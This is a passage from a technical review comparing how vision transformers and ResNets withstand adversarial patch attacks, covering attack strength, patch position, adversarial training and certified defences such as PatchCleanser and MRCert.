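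The mismatch between DeiT3-Huge's tokens and the adversarial square gives the model no visible protection. One square reduces its accuracy to 21.87%, compared with 55.27% for DeiT3-Large, which has 16-pixel tokens, so an exact match does not appear to be essential for the attack.

The mismatch is mild, however. Averaged over all 196 positions, a square covers 67% of the 14-pixel token it overlaps most, and never less than 33%. The patches that Gu and colleagues optimized at random positions almost always covered only part of each token, and they still fooled DeiT-small 47.9% of the time. The follow-up's attack also picks the square with the largest gradient, and it may have picked one of the 16 squares that cover a whole token more often than chance.

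The comparison also doesn't show that smaller tokens are harmful. DeiT3-Huge is a larger network than DeiT3-Large and splits the image into 256 tokens instead of 196. DeiT3-Small scored 21.34% with 16-pixel tokens, so a model can score low without smaller tokens. Among the CLIP transformers, the one with 14-pixel tokens did slightly better than the one with 16-pixel tokens, but both scores are so close to zero that the difference is weak evidence about token size.

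When the attacker changed 256 separate pixels instead of one square, DeiT3-Huge and DeiT3-Large had similar results, at 6.76% and 8.58%. DeiT3-Huge therefore seems to be at a disadvantage mainly against compact patches, even though those patches fit its grid less well.

### Changing only the token size

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run a patch attack on transformers that differ only in token size. FlexiViT, a vision transformer trained to work with many token sizes, would suit such a study because the same weights can process an image with larger or smaller tokens.

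Such a test would need one version with a fixed patch size and another with the patch matched to the token size. In the first, an aligned 16×16-pixel patch would give the attacker control of four whole 8-pixel tokens, one 16-pixel token, or a quarter of a 32-pixel token. If attacks depend on controlling whole tokens, 32-pixel tokens should help, and 8-pixel tokens might not. In the second, the attacker would always control exactly one token, but the patch would grow from 0.13% of the image with 8-pixel tokens to 2.04% with 32-pixel tokens. Either version alone would leave it unclear whether the number of tokens or the patch's area caused any change in robustness.

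The nearest evidence comes from models that keep 16-pixel tokens but take larger images. In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, increasing the image size from 224×224 to 384×384 pixels raised the number of tokens from 196 to 576 and cut each token's share of the image from 0.51% to 0.17%. Under their strongest class-token attack, DeiT-Base's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 40.6%, although a more thorough attack might shrink that gain. ViT-Base's accuracy rose only from 0.1% to 1.9%, so attacking one token in 576 damaged it almost as much as attacking one in 196.

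## Does the transformers' disadvantage survive stronger attacks and adversarial training?

The disadvantage almost disappears under the strongest attack tested so far, because that attack makes both kinds of network misclassify nearly every image. With a single 16×16 patch, Croce and Hein reduced DeiT-small to 0% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 to 1.2%. After adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, DeiT-small was more robust than ResNet-50, at 21.4% compared with 14.5%. However, the transformer remained less robust after adversarial training in a smaller pair of networks that Fu and colleagues attacked less thoroughly.

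### The same patch in six studies

The table compares attacks with one 16×16 patch on networks without adversarial training. All figures for accuracy and fooling rate are percentages.

| Study | Steps | Position | Images | ResNet-50, robust accuracy | Transformer, robust accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, 2021 study | up to 100 | largest gradient | 300 | 19.90 | DeiT 17.27 | – |
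| Joshi and colleagues, follow-up | up to 100 | largest gradient | 10,000 | 38.33 | DeiT3-Small 21.34, DeiT3-Base 44.87 | – |
| Fu and colleagues | 250 | random token | 2,500 | 31.57 | DeiT-small 7.41 | – |
| Fu and colleagues | 250 | largest gradient (ResNet) or most attention (DeiT) | 2,500 | 24.00 | DeiT-small 6.25 | – |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | 250, with momentum | top left corner | 1,000 | 49.0 | DeiT-Base 16.8 | – |
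| Lovisotto and colleagues | 250, with momentum | centre | 1,000 | 31.1 | DeiT-Base 20.9 | – |
| Croce and Hein | 20 everywhere, then 480 at the best fifth | search of 365 positions | 1,000 | 1.2 | DeiT-small 0.0 | – |
| Gu and colleagues | 10,000 | average over 196 tokens | 19,600 attacked images | – | – | ResNet-50 30.6, DeiT-small 61.5 |

ResNet-50's robust accuracy ranges from 1.2% to 49.0%, a wider spread than any gap between the two families in the table. Some of this spread may come from differences in how the ResNet-50 versions were trained, but most probably comes from the attacks, which differ in how they change the patch and where they place it.

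### More steps don't always make a stronger attack

The attack by Gu and colleagues seems to have been one of the weaker ones, even though it ran by far the most steps at each position. The random-token test by Fu and colleagues is a good comparison because it also averages over token positions. Its results, converted using clean accuracy, give fooling rates of about 91% for DeiT-small and 59% for ResNet-50, compared with 61.5% and 30.6% for the attack by Gu and colleagues. Gu and colleagues' images were probably easier than average, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 30 points.

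Step size is a more likely reason. Gu and colleagues changed each colour value by 2/255 at every step. Fu and colleagues started with a step size of 0.2 and reduced it by 5% every ten steps, while Croce and Hein started at 0.5, half the colour range. Large early steps let an attacker try very different patterns, and smaller later steps refine the best one. If every step is small, even 10,000 steps may only refine a poor pattern.

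The gap between the networks barely changed under the stronger attack. It was 31 points in Gu and colleagues' matched pair and about 32 in the random-token test, although the networks in that test were trained differently. A weak attack therefore probably doesn't fully explain the transformers' disadvantage at a typical position.

The attack's loss function matters too. Lovisotto and colleagues' strongest attack left DeiT-Base with 13.1% accuracy when the patch was in the top left corner. Croce and Hein put a patch in the same corner, but used the margin loss and their own step rule, and reduced the accuracy to 0%. The 13.1% therefore came entirely from weaknesses in the earlier attack.

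Most of the other studies maximize cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Let s_y and p_y be the score and probability of the correct class, and s_k and p_k those of a wrong class. The gradients of the cross-entropy are then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial s_y}=-(1-p_y),\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial s_k}=p_k$$

With cross-entropy loss, if the model gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, the gradient for that class's score is only 0.001 in size. With the margin loss, the gradients for the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class are always −1 and +1. This difference matters most for attacks whose steps are proportional to the gradient, such as those of Joshi and colleagues. Gu and colleagues and Lovisotto and colleagues use steps of a fixed size, so a small gradient doesn't slow their attacks. Cross-entropy may still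 make these attacks somewhat less efficient, because it pushes up every wrong class in proportion to its probability instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring one.

### Why position matters more for a ResNet

A patch in a fixed corner makes a ResNet look more robust than it is, because ResNets are easiest to fool near the centre of the image. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because central pixels can affect more of a ResNet's neurons. In ResNet-50's first layer, a corner pixel falls into four convolution windows, while a pixel far from the border falls into 9, 12 or 16. Later layers have the same imbalance at their own borders.

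In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, moving the patch from the corner to the centre shrank ResNet-50's lead over DeiT-Base from 32 points to 10. With the extra attention loss, which targets only the transformer, the lead shrank from 36 points to 19. The researchers had warned that a central patch might do more harm to a convolutional network.

An attacker who can search for the best position gains even more. Suppose that a patch fools a network with probability f at each position, and that the positions are independent. The chance that at least one of n positions works is

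$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Using the average fooling rates from Gu and colleagues for f gives:

| Positions tried | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 62% | 31 |
| 2 | 52% | 85% | 33 |
| 5 | 84% | 99% | 15 |
| 10 | 97% | almost 100% | 3 |

Real positions aren't independent. An image that resists a patch in one place is more likely to resist it elsewhere, so the gap should close more slowly than in the table. Still, the calculation shows how a large difference at a typical position can nearly vanish when the attacker searches over positions, even if the attack at each position stays the same.

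Croce and Hein tried both aligned and misaligned patch positions, which took about 42,000 steps per image, compared with 250 in *Patch-Fool*. They also used a better loss and better steps, so we can't tell which change lowered ResNet-50's accuracy the most. They ran the fixed-corner test only on DeiT-Base. If ResNet-50 kept high accuracy under the same attack in the corner, its apparent robustness in earlier studies would depend mainly on where the patch was, whereas accuracy near zero would mean that those studies had used weak attacks.

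### From one patch to four

*Patch-Fool* is more informative about attacks that use several patches, because it tests three model sizes in each family. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The attack maximizes only the classification loss and chooses patches by attention for DeiT and by gradient for the ResNets.

| Model | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
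| DeiT-tiny | 4.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.66 | 2.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| DeiT-small | 6.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.00 | 6.65 | 2.56 | 1.04 |
| DeiT-Base | 22.12 | 1.32 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.64 | 7.41 | 2.64 | 1.28 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the transformers are consistently less robust than ResNets of similar size. When the attack uses one patch, the gap is clear for the two smaller pairs but not for the largest. The results for DeiT-Base and ResNet-152 differ by 13 images out of 2,500, which is less than one standard error. DeiT-Base is 16 points more robust than DeiT-small, while ResNet-152 is no more robust than ResNet-50.

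The tie also depends on the choice of position. With random squares, ResNet-152 leads DeiT-Base by 7 points, at 32.09% against 24.76%. Selecting the square instead of picking it at random lowers ResNet-152's score by more than 9 points and DeiT-Base's by less than 3. This fits the other evidence that position matters more for ResNets.

Adding the attention loss breaks the tie by lowering DeiT-Base's accuracy to 18.95%, a gap of 3.7 points, or about three standard errors. But this gives the attacker a second loss designed for transformers and nothing comparable for ResNets. The extra loss also doesn't always strengthen the attack. For the full attack, Fu and colleagues report a gap of 16.31 points between ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, which implies an accuracy of 7.69% for DeiT-small, slightly higher than the 6.25% without the attention loss.

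With two patches, ResNet-152 classifies 7.41% of images correctly and DeiT-Base 1.32%. With four, ResNet-152 classifies 32 of the 2,500 images correctly and DeiT-Base one. The transformers remain at a disadvantage in all three pairs, but with four patches the gap is only about 1% of images or less.

### When both networks are close to zero

When Croce and Hein attacked images with one patch at a time, ResNet-50 withstood every patch they tried on 12 of 1,000 images, while DeiT-small did so on none. If the networks were equally robust, all 12 differences would favour the same network only about once in 2,000 trials. ResNet-50 therefore probably has a small advantage under this attack, but choosing it over DeiT-small would protect very few images.

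Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how many positions the patch works in, which matters if the attacker can't choose the position. Researchers could compare networks that score near zero by reporting the share of positions where the patch works, or the smallest patch that works on each image.

The higher scores from weaker attacks have a different problem, because they are only upper limits. Let a be a network's measured accuracy under attack and a* its accuracy against the best possible attack of the same kind. Then a* lies between 0 and a. For a ResNet R and a transformer T on the same images, this gives

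$$-a_T\le a_R^*-a_T^*\le a_R$$

*Patch-Fool* measured accuracies of 24.00% for ResNet-50 and 6.25% for DeiT-small, so ResNet-50's true lead could be as large as 24 points, or DeiT-small could truly lead by up to 6.25. On the images and networks that Croce and Hein tested, ResNet-50's true lead is between 0 and 1.2 points. Their attack therefore leaves little uncertainty about the worst case for one patch on these two networks.

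*Patch-Fool* contains examples of missed attacks. Four patches chosen at random left ResNet-50 with 0.60% accuracy, while four chosen by gradient left it with 1.04%. For ResNet-152, the figures were 1.00% and 1.28%. Some images that counted as robust in the main comparison had evidently withstood only a poor choice of patches.

### Adversarial training changes the order

Croce and Hein attacked adversarially trained networks that had learned to resist faint changes to the whole image, of at most four grey levels per colour value, but had not trained on patches. Such training could still help against patches, as a rough calculation shows. A 224×224 image has 150,528 colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, changing them all by 4/255 gives a total change of about 2,361, while a 16×16 patch can give a total change of at most 768. In a linear model with equally large weights everywhere,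 the patch would move the scores only about a third as far as the faint change. Real networks aren't linear, so resistance to faint changes doesn't guarantee resistance to patches.

The table gives the results on 1,000 images, in percent. In the one-patch column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands both aligned and misaligned patches. The last column is that figure divided by clean accuracy.

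| Model | Clean accuracy | Faint whole-image attack | One patch | Share of correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 66.4 | 35.6 | 21.4 | 32 |
| XCiT-small | 72.8 | 41.7 | 18.7 | 26 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 70.7 | 46.2 | 21.9 | 31 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 36.7 | 14.5 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9 | 36.7 | 16.3 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9 | 44.0 | 17.1 | 24 |
| Wide ResNet | 69.2 | 38.2 | 16.4 | 24 |

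DeiT-small leads ResNet-50 by 6.9 points, or about four standard errors. It also leads the retrained ResNet-50 by 5.1 points, so the result doesn't depend on one set of weights. The two original networks came from Bai and colleagues, who had found that a ResNet-50 with a smoother activation function could match DeiT-small against faint changes. The ResNet-50 does match it on those, at 36.7% against 35.6%. The transformer's advantage appears only when Croce and Hein switch to an attack that neither network was trained against.

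ConvNeXt-tiny, a convolutional network, is level with DeiT-small, so the new order doesn't put transformers ahead of convolutional networks in general. ConvNeXt-tiny leads the retrained ResNet-50 by 5.6 points, about as much as DeiT-small does, even though Croce and Hein trained the two convolutional networks in nearly the same way.

The modified ResNet-50's first layer cuts the image into separate squares, as a transformer does to make its tokens, and its later layers use a different kind of convolution. These changes raised its robustness to faint attacks by 7 points but left its patch robustness almost the same, at 17.1% against 16.3%. At least with adversarial training, starting from separate squares doesn't seem to make a ResNet more vulnerable to patches.

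DeiT-small's advantage extends to other concentrated attacks. When the attacker could change any 100 pixels, DeiT-small kept 24.5%, ConvNeXt-tiny 16.4% and the original ResNet-50 5.7%. When the attacker controlled a frame two pixels wide around the image, DeiT-small kept 25.8% and the retrained ResNet-50 24.3%, but that difference could be due to chance.

Adversarial training also stopped aligned patches from producing much higher losses on DeiT-small. On every adversarially trained network, the loss was highest where the patch covered features typical of the correct class. Alignment had no consistent effect on robust accuracy. DeiT-small's robust accuracy was 24.7% against aligned patches and 22.5% against misaligned ones, while ResNet-50's was 15.3% and 17.4%.

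A ResNet has no token grid, so its 2.1-point difference must come from something else, such as which parts of the image the two sets of positions cover. The 1.8-point advantage of misaligned patches on the ordinary XCiT-small could have a similar cause, so it is weaker evidence about tokens than its statistical significance suggests.

### A smaller pair gives a different answer

Fu and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 with a faster method and attacked up to four tokens. The limits below are the largest faint change allowed during training. They are in grey levels, and the accuracies are in percent.

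| Model and training limit | Clean accuracy | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny, 2 | 67.43 | 19.75 | 5.85 | 1.88 | 0.52 |
| DeiT-tiny, 4 | 66.35 | 22.48 | 6.25 | 2.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18, 4 | 60.13 | 23.48 | 11.58 | 6.09 | 2.69 |

With one patch, adversarial training shrinks ResNet-18's lead over DeiT-tiny from 8.7 points to 1.0, which is within sampling error. Fu and colleagues describe DeiT-tiny as still more vulnerable, which is reasonable by fooling rate because DeiT-tiny loses about 66% of its correct answers and ResNet-18 about 61%. With two patches, ResNet-18 leads by either measure.

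Fu and colleagues' results may differ from Croce and Hein's because Fu and colleagues tried one choice of squares per image, while Croce and Hein searched hundreds of positions. In the networks without adversarial training, choosing the position well hurt ResNets more than transformers, so a full search might make ResNet-18 less robust than DeiT-tiny. The smaller networks or the faster training method could also explain the difference.

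Croce and Hein measured DeiT-small's lead over ResNet-50 with only one patch. Among the smaller models, DeiT-tiny's accuracy still falls faster than ResNet-18's after adversarial training as the attacker gets more tokens. A second patch makes DeiT-tiny misclassify 72% of the images it still classified correctly with one, compared with 51% for ResNet-18. If the larger models follow the same pattern, ResNet-50 could overtake DeiT-small at two or more patches.

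### Benchmarks since 2025

Newer work confirms that position matters but doesn't repeat the strong attack on both families. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) introduced PatchMap, which tests patch positions exhaustively on ImageNet images, with more than 150 million model runs. It found "hot-spots" where even small patches cause confident errors. On ResNet-18, a 10×10 patch fooled the network on 27% of images when placed using an outline of the image's objects, compared with 18% at random positions and 14% at a fixed one.

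Patch position also mattered after adversarial training. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* found that placing patches by object outlines raised the success rate on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 31–36% to 39%. These placement methods don't re-optimize the patch for each position, so the success rates are weak evidence about the worst case.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) tests ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 (another convolutional network), ViT and Swin. It found that guided placement works better than placing the patch centrally or at random. But its comparison with other attacks uses 64×64-pixel patches, which cover at least nine whole 16-pixel tokens wherever they lie. Its tables also mark a lower "attack success rate" as a stronger attack, the reverse of the usual meaning, so its scores are hard to compare with those of other studies.

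*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) studies how well patches transfer to other networks and how to detect them. Transfer is a poor test of worst-case robustness, because a network can resist patches made for other models and still fail against one made for it. *CertMask* (2025) tests a ResNet, a ViT and a network without attention, and counts only images for which it can prove that no patch within the stated limits changes the answer. This gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, whereas testing with specific attacks gives an upper bound. However, the lower bound applies to a network combined with a defence, not to the network alone.

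As of December 2026, no published benchmark seems to compare transformers and convolutional networks with the same training using both a full position search and patches optimized for each network. Running Croce and Hein's attack with one to four patches on the matched pairs from Gu and colleagues would fill most of that gap.

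## What do defences built around tokens achieve?

Defences built around tokens can restore most of the accuracy that an adversarial patch destroys, but their success is usually weak evidence about why the patch worked. The most informative results come from certified defences, which prove that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer. Vision transformers do better than ResNets with these defences because they are more accurate when most of an image is hidden. This suggests that a patch does harm mainly through what it adds to a token rather than what it covers.

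### Finding and altering suspicious tokens

*STRAP-ViT* changes tokens before they reach the first attention layer, whereas smoothed attention changes the attention weights. It applies a softmax to each token's vector, which gives a list p of positive numbers that sum to one. It then compares this list with q, the average list for the same position in clean images:

$$s=\sqrt{H\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(p)-\tfrac12H(q)}$$

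H is the entropy, which is higher when a list spreads its total more evenly. The score s is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if the two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The defence selects at least K of the highest-scoring tokens, with K between 2 and 8, then applies a random combination of three operations that shrink or flatten their vectors. It requires no extra training.

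These are the accuracies of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, in percent:

| Attack | No defence | With STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LaVAN, one 40×40 patch | 7.4 | 79.2 |
| LaVAN, one 50×50 patch | 0.3 | 78.5 |
| RP2, five 25×25 patches | 3.1 | 73.4 |

None of these patches matches a token. Even a 40×40 patch has about six times the area of a token and touches 9 to 16 tokens. The paper doesn't say whether the patches were aligned with the token grid, but a patch of that size contains at least one whole token wherever it is placed. The results therefore don't show how well the defence would work against a single aligned 16×16 patch.

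The defence may succeed by altering only a small part of the patch. The researchers say that the altered tokens cover at least half of the patch, but two tokens can cover at most 512 of the 1,600 pixels in a 40×40 patch, or 32%. If the defence altered no more than that, the recovery is probably another sign that finished patches are fragile, since moving one by a single pixel also disables it. Like the test that restored one token in DETR, this result can't distinguish the effect of captured attention from that of changed content.

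The researchers tested an attacker who knew about the defence. This attacker kept the patch's score below the highest score in the clean image and optimized the patch to survive all three operations. Accuracy fell by at most 15% from the clean baseline, but the paper doesn't give the patch size or number of steps for this test, so a weak attack could explain the result.

Some of the other figures are unreliable. The results for two, three and four RP2 patches are identical to those for single patches from a different attack, and the study lists one accuracy as 100.3%. It includes no convolutional network.

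*ViTGuard* (2024), a detector that uses the model's attention, was tested against token-sized patches from Patch-Fool. The better of its two versions scored 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacked and clean images. But Patch-Fool deliberately draws attention to its patch, so this result doesn't show that ordinary patches also draw attention.

### Voting with most of the image hidden

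Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, built a defence that keeps a column of the image 19 pixels wide, blacks out the rest and has the model classify the result. It repeats this for all 224 columns, including those that wrap around the edge, and returns the class with the most votes. A transformer can skip the tokens that are completely hidden, which usually leaves 28 of the 196.

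A patch of width m can appear in at most Δ = m + b − 1 columns of width b. For a 16-pixel patch and 19-pixel columns, that is 34. In the worst case, the patch moves all 34 votes from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 68. The answer is therefore certain to survive if

$$n_{\text{winner}}-n_{\text{runner-up}}>2\Delta=68$$

If only two classes received votes, a vote of 147 to 77 would be enough. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the defence classifies correctly with such a guarantee. All figures in the table except the parameter counts are percentages, and the patches cover 1% or 2% of the image.

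| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 5 million | 52.3 | 27.3 | 22.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 50.6 | 24.1 | 19.8 |
| ViT-small | 22 million | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 126 million | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 |

The transformer leads in every pair, the reverse of most results for aligned patches on undefended networks. The two findings are compatible because the guarantee assumes that a patch controls every vote it touches. Certified accuracy therefore depends only on how well the network recognizes strips of an image, not on how much damage a patch actually does.

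This is some evidence against the idea that transformers are fragile because they depend heavily on individual tokens. A network with that problem should do badly when six-sevenths of its tokens are missing. The evidence is indirect because Salman and colleagues had trained these networks on strips, but DeiT-small's tolerance of natural corruption is also some evidence against the idea.

Architecture probably doesn't explain the whole lead. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on columns 37 pixels wide, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%, only 6 points below the transformer's. The transformers also started from DeiT's weights, which were trained with heavy augmentation, while the ResNets started from standard weights.

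Dropping the hidden tokens makes the defence faster but contributes little to its robustness. Accuracy on the strips barely changed when the transformer processed the black tokens instead of skipping them. With the defence, ViT-small took 14 seconds to classify 1,024 images, compared with about 150 seconds for ResNet-50.

### Why a guarantee must cover misaligned patches

Misaligned patches are harder than aligned ones for a defence that hides whole tokens, although aligned patches are the obvious concern for an undefended transformer. Suppose a simpler voting defence used 14 columns, each one token wide. Shifting an aligned 16×16 patch sideways by a pixel would make it span two columns instead of one.

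Suppose that the correct class gets 8 votes, the runner-up 5 and a third class 1. An aligned patch can at worst change the result to 7 against 6, so the correct class still wins, but a misaligned patch can change it to 6 against 7. A guarantee based only on aligned patches would therefore be false for this image, and a valid one would require a lead of more than four votes.

The same problem arises when a defence tries to cover the patch with a mask. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) states the usual requirement that, for every possible patch location, at least one mask must cover the entire patch. For aligned patches, 196 masks of one token each would be enough. A misaligned patch can touch four tokens, so the masks must hide blocks of 2×2 tokens. There are 13×13 = 169 such blocks, and each hides 1,024 pixels to remove a patch of 256. The model must then recognize the image with four times as many pixels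 hidden as with a one-token mask.

Salman and colleagues use one column for every pixel position to avoid depending on the grid. A 16-pixel patch touches exactly 34 columns, whether or not it is aligned with the grid.

### Filtering the image before the vote

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, added a filter in front of this voting defence. The filter replaces each pixel with a colour close to those of its neighbours, using windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. It gives more weight to neighbours that are close, similar in colour or important according to an attention map. The researchers placed LaVAN patches in the corners of ImageNet images and reported these robust accuracies, in percent:

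| Patches | Filter and vote, ViT | Vote only, ViT | Vote only, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1% of the image | 53.2 | 43.8 | 30.2 |
| Two, 1% each | 51.9 | 42.5 | 29.7 |
| Four, 1% each | 46.3 | 31.2 | 18.3 |
| One, 4% of the image | 36.7 | 35.3 | 20.1 |

The filter adds 15 points against four small patches but only 1.4 against one large patch with the same total area. This makes sense because, well inside a large patch, even the widest window contains only the attacker's pixels. The filter can blur the patch there, but it has no clean pixels to replace it with.

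The 1% patches are about 22 pixels wide. Placed in a corner, each covers one whole token and parts of three others, so the four patches give the attacker four complete tokens. The experiment didn't compare aligned and misaligned patches.

Khanal and colleagues describe no attack that accounts for the filter. An attacker who knew about it could try building the patch from flat areas wider than the windows, which the filter would leave nearly unchanged. The original guarantee doesn't apply either, because the filter can spread a patch's influence three pixels beyond its edge, and a patch that changes the attention map could affect the filtering of the whole image. The 46.3% is therefore best treated as a result against one attack, even though the researchers define robust accuracy using the vote margin from the certified defence.

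Their "clean" accuracy is also hard to interpret. It falls from 85.1% in the test with one 1% patch to 67.5% in the test with one 4% patch, although clean images contain no patch. The comparison with ResNet-50 is incomplete because the ResNet was tested with the vote but without the filter, which might help a ResNet just as much.

### Masking instead of voting

Most of the strongest recent defences hide much less of the image. They follow PatchCleanser, a 2022 method that works with any classifier. It certifies an image if the model gives the correct answer under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one mask covers it completely. With that mask in place, the model's answer stays correct whichever second mask the defence adds. These matching answers let the defence identify the correct class without knowing where the patch is.

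Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, compared three newer defences on the same type of vision transformer. These are their ImageNet results, in percent, for one patch that may lie anywhere:

| Defence | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 16×16 patch | Certified, 32×32 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT-CrossCert | Voting | 71.4 | 50.9 | 41.2 |
| PatchCURE | Masking | 81.6 | 63.5 | 53.4 |
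| MRCert | Masking | 81.3 | 57.8 | 39.5 |

Voting has improved little since 2021, when Salman and colleagues' ViT-Base reached 38.3% certified accuracy against 32×32-pixel patches. Masking has clearly higher clean accuracy than voting, and PatchCURE, published in 2024, has the highest certified accuracy at both patch sizes.

MRCert gives up some certified accuracy so that it can certify images in which a patch has already changed the model's answer. It does this by testing combinations of up to four masks. PatchCURE can certify a clean image in advance, but not one where the attack has already succeeded. Among images on which a real 16×16 patch attack had fooled the model, MRCert returned the correct class with a certificate for 35.1%, while PatchCURE did so for none. That makes MRCert the strongest successor from 2025 or 2026 whose guarantee has a complete proof, but Zhou and colleagues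 tested it only on transformers.

*CertMask* reports much higher figures, including 77.6% for a ViT and 72.2% for a ResNet against 1% patches, but its proofs are incomplete. It arranges the masks so that exactly six cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree, it returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the most common class if no class does. The theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this rule returns the correct class.

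For example, suppose the model is correct on the six images where a mask covers the patch and on one other, but the patch makes it choose the same wrong class on all the rest. The correct class then appears seven times, so no class appears exactly six times, and the defence chooses the most common class, which is wrong. CertMask's figures are therefore not proven lower bounds on accuracy under attack, although the paper presents them that way.

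The same paper also ran PatchCleanser on three kinds of network, all fine-tuned on images with random squares hidden. The certified accuracies, in percent, were:

| Network | Clean accuracy without defence | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.8 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| ResNetV2-50 | 82.3 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.2 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 50.7 |

ResMLP has tokens but no attention, and it does about as well as the ResNet on masked images. Having tokens therefore doesn't seem to be enough to match the transformer's performance on them. The transformer's advantage may come from attention, but it may also come from size, since ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as a ResNet-50.

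Training can also change certified accuracy by far more than the 8 or 9 points that separate these networks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena and Verma, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to a ResNet-50 that recognizes traffic signs. With normal training, the defence certified 4.8% of images, because a single mask could hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. When the same architecture was trained on images with pairs of the defence's masks applied, the defence certified 60.0%.
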